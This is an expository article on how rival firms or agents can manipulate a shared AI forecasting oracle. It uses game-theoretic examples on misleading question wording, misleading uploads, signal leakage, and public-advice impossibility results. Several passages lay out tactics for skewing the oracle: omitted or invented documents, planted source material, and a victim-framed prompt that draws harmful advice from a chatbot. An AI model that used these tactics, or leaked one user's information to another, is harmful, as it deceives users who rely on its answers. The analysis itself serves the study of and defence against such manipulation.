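# Strategic manipulation of a shared AI oracle by the competitors who query it

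## One oracle and many rivals: the setting and the basic concepts

A shared oracle is one predictive AI whose answers several parties with conflicting interests use. Two companies might ask the same system how much their customers will buy next winter, or two AI agents bargaining over a contract might both ask it how a court would rule. These users want accurate answers for themselves, but they may also want the other side to get worse ones, and each can try to use the shared system to make that happen. Research on such manipulation draws on the economics of information, studies of betting markets and computer security. Manipulation became a practical concern in 2026, when AI forecasters became about as good as the best human ones.

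The word "oracle" comes from a proposal in AI safety. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a machine that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to direct the future, and limiting it to answering questions seemed to be a way to deny it most of that power. They concluded that even a machine limited in this way would be hard to control. They were concerned with danger from the machine itself, and mostly imagined a single owner asking the questions.

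A second owner with opposed interests adds a problem even if the machine is harmless and honest, because the people asking are now working against each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems that each serve their own side faithfully can still conflict if the sides want different things.

### Two suppliers and one forecaster

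Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell road salt to the same towns. Each must decide in September how much to ship in for the winter, and neither can change the amount later. Both consult the same AI forecaster, which gives the probability that demand will be strong. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten of them happen.

In this kind of rivalry, which economists call Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and total output sets the price. Suppose the price in dollars per tonne is 120 minus total shipments (in thousands of tonnes) if demand is strong, and 80 minus total shipments if it is weak. If the probability of strong demand is 0.7, the expected price is 108 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are Alder's and Birch's shipments and 108 is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 80. Ignoring costs, Alder's expected revenue is *a* × (108 − *a* − *b*), which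 is largest when *a* = (108 − *b*)/2. Likewise, Birch's is largest when *b* = (108 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm ships 36,000 tonnes. The expected price is then $36 per tonne, and each firm's expected revenue is $1.296 million.

This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. If Alder shipped 40,000 tonnes while Birch stayed at 36,000, the price would drop to $32 and Alder would take in less, $1.28 million.

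Now suppose Alder pushes the forecast that Birch sees down to 0.4, while Alder knows that 0.7 is right. Birch works from an expected figure of 96 and ships 32,000 tonnes. Alder's best reply is 38,000, the expected price is $38, and Alder takes in $1.444 million. That is $148,000 more than Alder would have earned had Birch seen the true forecast, while Birch earns $80,000 less. Alder gains because a pessimistic rival ships less and leaves more of the market open. Whether a user gains by pushing a rival's forecast down or up depends on how the users compete. If these firms competed by setting prices, Alder would usually prefer Birch to be too optimistic, since an optimistic rival charges more.

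Alder has four routes to a gain of this sort, and they need different amounts of access and dishonesty.

The mildest form of manipulation is to choose the wording of the question. Alder can include a gloomy premise ("given the budget cuts in the northern counties, how likely is a strong season?") and hope that it biases the answer. Wording can also help Alder when the forecaster makes no error. An accurate forecaster will give a low probability that demand will exceed a very high figure and a high probability that it will exceed a modest one, so Alder can show Birch's bank whichever true answer suits Alder.

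Alder can also supply false or partial information. Many forecasting systems accept documents from the user, and a shared one might pool what its users upload. Alder may hold a private signal, which is information about the outcome that only one user has, such as a county's promise to double its order. It can leave that promise out of the order book it uploads, or invent a cancellation. An omission is much harder to punish than an invention, because every line left in the file is true.

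Inference works in the other direction, from the oracle to the user. Suppose Birch asks the same question every morning, and on the day after Alder's upload the oracle's probability of a strong season falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The odds have gone from 7:3 to 2:3. If the oracle updates by the rules of probability and nothing else has changed, the new evidence must be 3.5 times as likely in a weak season as in a strong one. Birch has learned roughly what Alder's file implied without seeing it. This is an example of leakage, which is information about one user that another can infer from the oracle's answers or behaviour.

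The last route is to exploit other people's reliance on the answer, which may require only reading what the oracle says. Suppose the forecast is public advice, meaning that every user can see it and gets the same answer. The forecast is 0.7, but Alder has a private signal that the right number is 0.85. Birch trusts the forecast, so Alder can predict that Birch will ship 36,000 tonnes. Alder ships 39,000 and expects to take in $1.521 million. If the forecast had reflected the signal, both firms would have shipped 38,000 and Alder would have expected $1.444 million. Alder therefore expects to gain $77,000 by keeping quiet while Birch follows the forecast. Reliance can also matter because some forecasts are performative, meaning that publishing them changes the probability of what they predict. For example, a widely read forecast of a salt shortage may lead towns to stock up.

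All these sums assume that Birch believes the forecast. If Birch knew about Alder's upload and motive, it would discount the forecast's fall to 0.4, perhaps entirely. If it ignored the fall entirely, Alder would gain nothing by lying, but it also couldn't convey true bad news. Economists therefore look beyond the profit from a single successful trick and study equilibria, asking how much information users can still convey when each foresees what the others will do. Whether real firms or AI agents foresee that much is an empirical question.

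### Paying for honesty, and reading prices

The operator of the oracle might try to pay for truthful reports using a proper scoring rule. This is a payment formula under which people maximise their expected reward by stating the probability they actually believe, provided the statement does not affect the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is a loss, so lower is better.

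Take someone who believes that the chance of a strong season is 0.7 and who reports some number *r*. The expected loss is

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*².

Reporting the honest number, 0.7, gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9, to sound surer, gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For any report *r*, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)², so a departure from 0.7 in either direction raises the expected penalty by the square of its size.

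Under this rule, a reporter who cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly. But Alder has an outside stake, a gain that depends on the forecast or its effects, apart from any reward for accuracy. Suppose the operator charges Alder $1 million per unit of Brier loss. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.7 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected loss, or $90,000. If the forecaster passes Alder's number unchanged to a trusting Birch, the lie brings in $148,000, which leaves Alder $58,000 ahead after the penalty.

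A prediction market is another way of paying for accuracy. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability, so 70 cents means about 70%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 80% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at 70, and buying pushes the price up. Settlement is the decision, made after the event, on which outcome occurred and which contracts pay. Someone with an outside stake can trade at a loss to move the price, much as Alder accepts the Brier penalty. But when a contract is mispriced, everyone else can profit by trading against the manipulator. Birch has no comparable way to make money by correcting the forecast.

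Prediction markets matter to this subject for a second reason, which is that AI forecasters read them.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

People have a reason to manipulate a forecaster only if others have reason to trust it. For some years, the standard for forecasting has been the superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified by their unusually good records. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model in their sample, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. That result came from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts.

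The news that the gap had closed comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested whether it could reject the hypothesis that a given AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equality, but that is weaker than showing that equality holds, so the "likely" in the title is warranted. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms. AI had already matched the superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series such as stock prices.

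*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores on ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50-50 gets 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, the average ordinary human forecast 62.8 and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. Someone would score 68.9 by putting 68.9% on every event that then happened and 31.1% on every event that did not. Even the best forecaster is therefore far from perfect, which leaves plenty of room for a user with a good private signal to improve on the forecast.

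The weak point is the human side of the comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical adjustment that, by its own account, grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly criticizes this human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work to clients, but its objections are specific. It says the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often.

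Good Judgment's complaint about copying matters for manipulation because anyone who can move a market price can also move the answer of an AI that relies on it. Part of such an AI's accuracy also comes from the market. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the model was shown. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and attributed one of its forecasts to heavy reliance on market-based trackers. The GPT-4.5 figure may not hold for the current leaders, whose independence from market prices Good Judgment calls unexplored.

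Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the stale baseline by having its professional forecasters and the competing bots answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence that either team is better (two-sided p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The spring figure was based on 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead, so results like these could easily miss a real difference of a few points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, which is better than the team scores suggest.

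Together, the two comparisons suggest that the best AI forecasters are about as good as top humans on ordinary questions that have a definite answer within months. General-purpose models are close behind, with a lag of about six months according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Competitors, however, would often ask conditional questions, such as what the price will be if Birch ships 40,000 tonnes. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts, roughly a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on plain ones. The experts he consulted still placed AI below top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. Even an accurate conditional forecast can be mistaken for a causal claim. Birch usually ships more when it expects a strong season, so the accurate answer to "how likely is strong demand if Birch ships more?"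 will be a high probability, although extra shipments don't create demand. A user who wanted to mislead others could quote that answer as evidence that they do.

Rivals could also interfere with these systems through the material they read. Cassi's system, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and has several models make forecasts, which another model combines. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Much of these systems' advantage over humans comes from reading so many documents. This also makes their forecasts depend on text written by other people, some of whom may care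 what the forecast is.

### Why most of the evidence is indirect

To study this kind of manipulation, one would want records of two opposed users querying the same AI forecaster over many rounds with real money at stake, including what each typed and what each then did. Very few such records exist, and the accuracy tournaments do not provide them. In the spring 2026 tournament, outside bot-makers competed for $50,000, and both the winning bot and Metaculus's own drew on the same commercial news service, AskNews. But each bot made its own forecast, so there was no common forecaster to game.

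Part of the reason is that researchers have mostly studied AI systems one at a time. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation", and that advanced systems still rarely interacted with one another, though some groups of AI agents were already trading assets worth millions of dollars. Another part is that AI forecasters have been good enough to be worth corrupting for less than a year.

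The available evidence instead comes from neighbouring cases. Formal models predict what rational users would do, but the predictions depend on assumptions about what each user knows and how far ahead it thinks. In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to mislead a small market or an adviser's other clients. These experiments show how humans respond to the temptation, but they usually involve no AI. In field experiments, researchers place manipulative bets in real prediction markets, where other traders can profit by correcting the distorted prices. Security researchers attack real AI systems with crafted questions and false documents, generally with one attacker and no rival who notices and adapts. Observers have also studied systems that competitors already consult, such as pricing software. The stakes there are real, but outsiders can usually see only the resulting prices, because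 the firms keep their queries and the data they supply private.

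## Models of public advice given to opponents

An operator that wants to stay neutral between competing users could give them all the same answers. A chatbot that knows nothing about its users already does this, since any user can get any of its answers by asking the right question. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked whether such public advice can help one side of a conflict without also helping the other.

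The paper begins with three prompts to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, the model refused. When the user posed as someone who expected a coworker to do this to them and asked what to watch for, it gave a list that included publicly correcting someone on small things. A bully can therefore get the list by asking the victim's question. Finally, the model was told that the person asking might be lying, and was asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. It replied that no answer could do that, and suggested steps that are more useful to a victim than to a bully, such as keeping brief notes.

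That cautious answer may also have been less useful to a real victim. To find out whether this loss is avoidable, Mattsson and colleagues modelled a single contest between a defender and an attacker, with an AI that tries to help the defender but cannot tell who is asking. Most of their games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. They don't think most real conflicts are zero-sum, but "helping" and "harming" have exact meanings in such games.

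### Facts that both sides can use

In one game, a treasure lies at location A or location B with equal probability, and each of two players picks one place to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2.

Without advice, each player's expected payoff is 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always goes there. Half the time the attacker guesses right and they split it, which gives her 1/2, and half the time he guesses wrong and she gets 1, so her expected payoff is 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the treasure and split it, so she gets 1/2 again. Vaguer public hints don't help her either, because the game is symmetric and any hint is worth as much to the attacker as to her.

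The oracle can do better when some facts are useful to only one side. A second game has four equally likely states. The defender chooses top or bottom, the attacker chooses left or right, and one of them gets 1 while the other gets 0.

| State | Whose choice matters | The defender gets 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| A | the defender's | she chooses bottom |
| B | the defender's | she chooses top |
| C | the attacker's | he chooses right |
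| D | the attacker's | he chooses left |

With no advice, she expects 1/2 whatever anyone does. If the AI always announces the state, she wins in A and B and the attacker wins in C and D, so she still expects 1/2. If the AI instead announces the state only when it is A or B, and otherwise sends a message that could mean either C or D, she still wins in A and B. In C and D the attacker has to guess, so she averages 1/2 there and 3/4 overall. Private access to the AI would give her no more, because her choice makes no difference in C and D.

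To use this trick, an oracle would have to know which facts each side can act on, and the best selection can be very hard to compute. *Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games* (Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi, 2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard even in simple games about guarding identical treasures at identical locations, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues showed that in zero-sum games more generally, even getting arbitrarily close to the best selection is NP-hard.

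### Advice on what to do

Users may also know all the facts and want help planning. Suppose the defender can guard one of two warehouses each night and the attacker can rob one. The north warehouse holds goods worth 1, the south holds goods worth 3, and a guard stops any robbery. If the defender always guarded the south, the attacker would rob the north, so she has to randomise. Her best plan is to guard the south with probability 3/4. He then expects 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 from robbing the north and 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 from robbing the south, and no other plan of hers would make his best expected gain lower.

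Now suppose the oracle publishes the defender's plan. To find his own best plan, the attacker checks which targets give him the highest average gain against hers. Here the two warehouses tie. He then looks for the mix of those targets that makes her indifferent between the options she uses. If he robs the north with probability *q*, she loses 3 × (1 − *q*) on average by guarding the north and *q* by guarding the south. The two losses are equal when *q* is 3/4, so he should rob the north, the poorer warehouse, three nights in four.

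With two warehouses, he could do this calculation without help. When each side has thousands of options, the hard part is finding the few worth using. He can learn these from her published plan, and then he only has to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues proved that this works in every generic zero-sum game, which roughly means a game without exact coincidences among its payoffs. Almost all games are generic, and in a generic game the equations have a single solution.

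It follows directly, as the main theorem, that if the AI's advice is public and always gives the defender enough to compute her best plan, then in every generic game the attacker also has what he needs to compute his. The theorem assumes that he can compute anything she can, that he can solve linear equations, and that she has no secret key that lets her alone decode the advice. An AI could avoid helping the attacker by advising the defender privately or by giving no advice.

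The result matters only if the attacker couldn't have found his plan unaided, which depends on an unproven assumption about computation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. DET is the class of problems within P that reduce to computing the determinant of a matrix, and it includes the linear equations above. Many processors working in parallel can solve problems in DET very quickly. Computer scientists conjecture that some problems in P can't be divided among processors in this way, which would make DET strictly smaller than P. Solving a zero-sum game from scratch is as hard as any problem in P. If the two classes were equal, the attacker would need no advice, and we would learn nothing about the AI from the theorem.

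Even if the conjecture is right, the gap between DET and P rarely stops a real attacker, since an ordinary laptop can solve quite large zero-sum games. Mattsson and colleagues also give an example with a wider gap. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker sends a force half as strong as all the guards together against one target. The attacker should choose the left target with probability 2/3 if the guards can be split into two groups of equal strength, and 1/2 if they can't. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, but the defender's best plan uses one whenever it exists, so publishing the plan gives the attacker the answer. The theorem applies here only if the attacker can't solve the problem alone, which requires P ≠ NP.

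Assumptions like these can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog *Computational Complexity*. That hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, so refuting it doesn't disprove either of the assumptions used here, but it is a reason to be less confident in them.

The theorem also sounds worse for the defender than it is. In the warehouse game, if she guards the south with probability 3/4, she loses at most 3/4 a night on average, even to an attacker who has read her plan. By publishing the plan, she gives up only the chance to exploit his mistakes. The theorem rules out only full help in every game. It leaves open how much safety an oracle could gain by being slightly less helpful.

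### When a helpful oracle hurts the side it favours

Outside zero-sum games, a player can lose by being better informed. Alder and Birch, the road-salt firms from the previous section, face a 0.7 chance of strong demand. Each ships 36,000 tonnes and expects to make $1.296 million. Suppose an oracle could tell Birch exactly how much Alder was about to ship, and Alder knew this. Alder could then ship 54,000 tonnes, confident that Birch would respond by cutting its own shipment to 27,000. The expected price would fall to $27 a tonne, and Alder would expect to make $1.458 million and Birch only $729,000.

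Birch loses because Alder knows that Birch will learn Alder's move. (Both firms couldn't have such an oracle at once. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) points out that one player has to commit to a move before an oracle can report it.) Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) found in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that, generically, any game can be altered slightly so that a player has more information but does worse, unless the allowed changes are restricted. In zero-sum games, however, a player's own extra information can't hurt her, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) explain in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*. She can always fall back on her old plan, which guarantees her old payoff whatever her opponent expects.

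Mattsson and colleagues built two games in which a competent AI that shares the defender's goals leaves her worse off. In the first, the AI knows who she is and can speak to her privately. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses left or right. Each cell gives her payoff, then his.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
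| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, guessing is too risky, so she declines. The attacker foresees this and chooses right over left, which gives her 3. With the AI, she always knows the state, and a correct guess gives her 1 more than declining, whichever side he picks. He foresees this and switches to left, so she gets 2. He gets 1 with or without the AI, so her loss doesn't benefit him.

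In the second game, the AI can only speak publicly, but it can prove what it says. The defender is strong or weak with equal probability, and the attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack.

| His choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. He makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose an AI knows which she is. When she is strong, the AI helps her by proving it, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. But an attacker who hears nothing then concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff with the AI is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, compared with 2 without it.

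Each disclosure helps her when the AI makes it. The harm comes from what the attacker infers when the AI says nothing, and the AI can't prevent it just by deciding to keep quiet. Even if he expected silence, the AI would gain by speaking up whenever she was strong, so he has no reason to expect silence. If the AI could commit beforehand to saying nothing, the payoffs would return to the original 3 and 2, because he could no longer infer anything from its silence.

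Committing to a vaguer rule could work even better. In the second game, suppose the AI commits to sending a reassuring message for 75% of strong defenders and 35% of weak ones, chosen at random, and the attacker knows these rates. After the message, he thinks the defender is strong with probability 0.68 and does best not to attack. Without it, he puts the probability at 0.28 and makes a minor attack. The defender expects 2.55, more than the 2 she gets from silence. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, studies commitments of this general kind, in which the first mover fixes a random signalling rule in advance and can gain by it.

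None of this works unless the attacker believes the commitment. The operator of a real forecaster could publish a list of questions it refuses to answer for anyone, and outsiders could test whether it refuses them. Commitments about private advice are harder to verify, because a rival can't see what the oracle tells someone else and would need an auditor.

### Vetting users, questioning them, or telling them less

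The most direct way around the theorem is to find out who is asking. AI companies already do this for some models. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at cyberattack to release broadly, and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Vetting shuts out honest users who haven't been approved, and learning more about users intrudes on their privacy.

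An AI might instead question the user. Mattsson and colleagues suggest asking the supposed victim what the coworker has done so far and how it felt, or watching for answers that take suspiciously long. But an attacker can make up a story, or behave well for several conversations and then ask for what he wants. The questions therefore help only if the AI can check the answers or if faking them takes more effort than the advice is worth to the attacker.

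The AI could also make its answers less precise, for example by adding random errors, so that nobody can compute a perfect plan from them. This would also make the answers less accurate for honest users. Companies compete on how useful their models are and train them to satisfy requests, so a developer that did this would have to accept a commercial loss that its competitors might not.

Vetting can also be temporary. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models an AI lab that decides how many weeks defenders get to use a new AI model before attackers do. The defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and the quality of its AI model determines its chance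 of success.

When the attacker and defender always have the same model, upgrading both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is a week of damage from an unpatched exploit. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26. Under the assumed cost of delay, the lab does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start.

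These figures depend on success rates that nobody measured. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated the rates from benchmark results. Their average estimates imply that with GPT-4o, a defender would need about 35 weeks to ship a patch and an attacker about 39 weeks to have an exploit. With Mythos Preview, the defender would need 10 weeks and the attacker 7. Better shared models therefore fail to help the defender partly because the panel judged that newer models had improved more at writing exploits than at patching. A head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the rates in line with the panel's disagreements. But because one model played all five experts, they may share mistakes that this check can't catch.

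### From attackers to commercial rivals

All of these remedies require the operator to know which side it wants to help. Alder and Birch are both legitimate customers, so vetting would admit them both, and giving one a head start would be favouritism.

Commercial rivals have less to fear from public advice than the players in the treasure game. With only the 0.7 forecast, Alder and Birch each expect $1.296 million. If both knew from a perfect public forecast whether demand would be strong, each would ship 40,000 tonnes in a strong season and about 26,700 in a weak one, and each would expect about $1.333 million. Both gain because they can match supply to demand.

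Models in which the game is played only once may also overstate the value of private advice. Conitzer and colleagues analyse an infinitely repeated zero-sum game in which the facts never change, only one player knows them, and each player sees the other's moves but not the payoffs. In the long run, private knowledge is worth exactly as much as the best public disclosure. In the treasure game, both are worth nothing, because an attacker who sees the defender return to the same place every day will follow her there. If the facts change every round, as they might with a new forecast each season, her past moves reveal nothing about the current facts, and private advice keeps its value.

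Mattsson and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows the state of the world and that both players trust it. The players cannot deceive the AI because it needs no information from them. By contrast, a forecaster that learned about demand from Alder's order book would depend on what Alder chose to upload, so Alder could mislead it.

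## Models of what rivals tell a shared oracle and learn from its answers

An oracle that bases its forecasts on users' reports can give one user's private signal away to another, even if it publishes only a single number. Suppose an unknown shock θ will raise or lower the price of road salt this winter. Before seeing any evidence, everyone gives θ a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Alder's signal, *s*₁, is θ plus an error of variance 1, and Birch's signal, *s*₂, is θ plus an independent error of the same variance. The best estimate of θ weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior guess of 0 and the two signals all have precision 1, so an oracle that knows both signals publishes

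μ = (0 + *s*₁ + *s*₂)/3.

Alder multiplies the answer by 3 and subtracts *s*₁, which leaves exactly *s*₂. If Alder's signal is 0.5 and the oracle publishes 0.6, Birch's signal must be 1.3.

The oracle can blur this by adding random noise to each report before using it. Let the noise terms *v*₁ and *v*₂ be independent with variance *m*. Each report now deserves less weight, and the answer becomes

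μ = (*s*₁ + *v*₁ + *s*₂ + *v*₂)/(3 + *m*).

When Alder multiplies the oracle's answer by 3 + *m* and subtracts *s*₁, it gets *s*₂ + *v*₁ + *v*₂, which is Birch's signal plus noise of variance 2*m*. Half of that variance comes from *v*₁, the noise in Alder's own report, which protects Birch only because the oracle keeps it secret. If each firm added the noise to its own report before sending it, Alder could subtract *v*₁ too, leaving noise of variance *m*.

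More users also make the leak less specific. With ten firms, Alder would recover only the sum of the other nine signals, unless it could compare the oracle's answers from before and after a particular rival reported.

In some settings, a designer can make leaked information useless rather than prevent the leak. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies auctions in which some bidders may see other people's bids before making their own. A second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, still works when bids leak, because bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. In the road salt example, leaked information remains useful because the best amount for Alder to ship depends on how much Birch ships.

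### Why two rivals would rather not share

Firms that foresee the leak may report nothing. Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, asked whether adding noise to the reports could persuade such firms to share. In their model, the firms are Cournot rivals, like Alder and Birch, and each has a private signal of demand. A platform, which acts as the shared oracle, first announces how much noise it will add to each report. Each firm then decides whether to join. Only firms that join report their signals and receive the oracle's estimate. All the firms then choose quantities.

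Suppose the price per tonne, in dollars, is 108 + 20θ minus total shipments in thousands of tonnes. With no signals, each firm would expect revenue of $1.296 million, as before. The table shows how much more revenue each firm expects when it has its own signal, depending on which firms also see their rival's signal. Both firms know who sees what.

| Who sees both signals | Alder's extra revenue | Birch's extra revenue |
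|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Both firms | $29,600 | $29,600 |
| Alder only | $38,900 | $22,200 |
| Birch only | $22,200 | $38,900 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder earns more by keeping its signal private. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Gal-Or, 1985) reaches the same conclusion in a model where each firm decides how fully to reveal its signal to the others, and the only equilibrium has no sharing. In the table, the firms also earn less when both share than when neither does. Sharing helps each firm predict demand, but it also leads both to ship large amounts in the same seasons, which lowers the price just when it would have been high.

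This result is specific to information about demand. *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) reviews literature showing that Cournot rivals with independent private costs would gain by committing to reveal them. A rival that learns a firm's costs are low will cut its output just when that firm wants to produce more. *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993) covers nearly all the earlier models as special cases and traces their seemingly conflicting results to a few principles like these.

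In Liu and Rahimian's model, a firm can't take its rival's signal without giving its own, so the two firms are choosing between the first two rows of the table. They still prefer not to share, with or without noise. With noise of variance 1, as large as the error in each firm's signal, each firm would expect an extra $30,500 if both shared. With more noise, the figure rises towards $32,000 but never reaches it. A very small amount of noise lowers the figure slightly compared with no noise, to $29,200 at a variance of 0.1. Liu and Rahimian proved that joining loses money for two identical firms at every level of noise and every quality of signal. Noise equally reduces what Birch and Alder learn from each other, and the answer contains no other information.

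### Giving rivals a reason to join

The result changes if the oracle has a signal of its own. Suppose that signal is as precise as each firm's. If both firms join and the oracle adds no noise, each expects an extra $33,300. If Alder stays out while Birch joins, Alder expects only $26,400, because it misses the oracle's signal and faces a rival that has it. In this example, both firms will join even if the oracle's signal is less precise than theirs, as long as its error variance is no more than about 5.2 times that of a firm's signal.

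The option to join may leave both firms worse off. When the oracle's error variance is 5, each firm expects an extra $30,600 if both join, $30,500 if it alone stays out, $35,300 if it alone joins, and $32,000 if neither joins. Each firm earns more by joining, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if the oracle didn't exist. Both gain from the oracle only if its signal is at least 57% as precise as their own.

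Noise becomes useful when the oracle's own signal is too poor to attract the firms. Liu and Rahimian proved that with any external signal, however weak, enough noise makes joining worthwhile. In the proof, the noise grows until the firms' reports hardly matter, so a firm that joins gets the oracle's signal while revealing almost nothing. But the noise also limits what the oracle learns from the firms. If the oracle's error variance is 10, it must add noise with a variance of about 7 to each report. Each report then has a total error variance of 8 instead of 1, so the oracle learns an eighth as much from it. An AI forecaster that searches the news has information of its own, so it could probably attract competing users, but they might contribute little to its accuracy.

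With more firms, limiting access to contributors can be enough by itself to make firms share, because a firm that stays out loses the pooled signals of all the others. When signal errors have the same variance as demand, three or four firms still won't share, but five will. Three firms share only if the error variance is below about 0.47 times the variance of demand, and ten firms only if it is below about 1.39 times. As the number of firms grows, this cutoff rises toward 1.618, the golden ratio. Above that ratio, no number of firms will share without some other incentive.

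These thresholds determine when full sharing can last, but they don't guarantee that it will start. A firm that joins an empty pool gets back only its own report, so it is also an equilibrium for no firm to share. To rule out that equilibrium, Liu and Rahimian require the operator to make joining profitable no matter how many firms have already joined.

The rule of "no contribution, no access" predates digital platforms. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, found that firms would share demand information under this rule, and benefit from doing so, if their costs were sufficiently convex, meaning that the cost of producing each extra unit rises steeply enough. Such firms raise output less when they learn that demand is high, so a shared forecast causes less oversupply. Kirby also found that sharing always increased expected consumer surplus, the benefit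 buyers get beyond what they pay.

Buyers gain in the road salt example as well. If Alder and Birch shared their signals without noise, the towns would gain about $11,300 and the two firms together would lose about $4,700. An operator that cared about total welfare would therefore want the firms to share even though they don't want to. Liu and Rahimian conclude that the operator should add only enough noise to get everyone to join, since any more would make the forecast worse without adding participants. In some of their simulations, even that much noise left total welfare lower than with no sharing.

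That last finding may be too pessimistic. The welfare formula behind it assumes that firms rely only on the published answer, but when the answer is noisy, a firm would still use its own unblurred signal. For two firms that share through an oracle with no signal of its own and noise of variance 1, the formula puts the total value of their information, to firms and buyers together, at $88,900, well below the $112,000 they would generate without sharing. If the firms also use their own signals, the total is $112,600, slightly more than without sharing.

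### Whether the reports would be true

All of this assumes that firms report their signals honestly, but they have a much stronger incentive to lie than to stay out. Suppose both firms have joined, the oracle adds no noise, and everyone takes reports at face value. If Alder understates its signal by 1, equivalent to $20 a tonne, the published estimate falls by a third of that and Birch ships about 2,200 tonnes less. Alder, which knows the true estimate, expects to earn $81,000 more. The decision whether to share was worth only $2,400 to each firm.

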